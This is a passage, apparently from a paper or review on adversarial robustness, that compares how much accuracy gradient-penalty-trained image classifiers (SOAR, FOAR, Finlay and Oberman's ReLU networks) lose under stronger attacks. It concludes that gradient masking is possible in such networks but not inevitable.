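Except for SOAR's, every drop is within or close to the range of 2.3 to 6.1 points that Sriramanan and colleagues found for ten other defences. Ma and colleagues tested the first-order penalty FOAR on the same architecture as SOAR, and it lost only 3.6 points when automatic PGD switched from the cross-entropy loss to the targeted logit loss.

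Finlay and Oberman had reached a similar conclusion about their ReLU networks. They tested them with PGD, with the Carlini–Wagner attack, with a gradient-free attack that moves along the decision boundary, and with an attack that does not rely on gradients at the original image. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other attacks did better on a significant share. Their published figures already account for these cases.

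None of these audits used an attack designed against the penalty, and such an attack might still lower the figures. But the networks that passed withstood the kinds of attack that exposed masking in SOAR, so masking is possible in networks trained with a gradient penalty but not inevitable.
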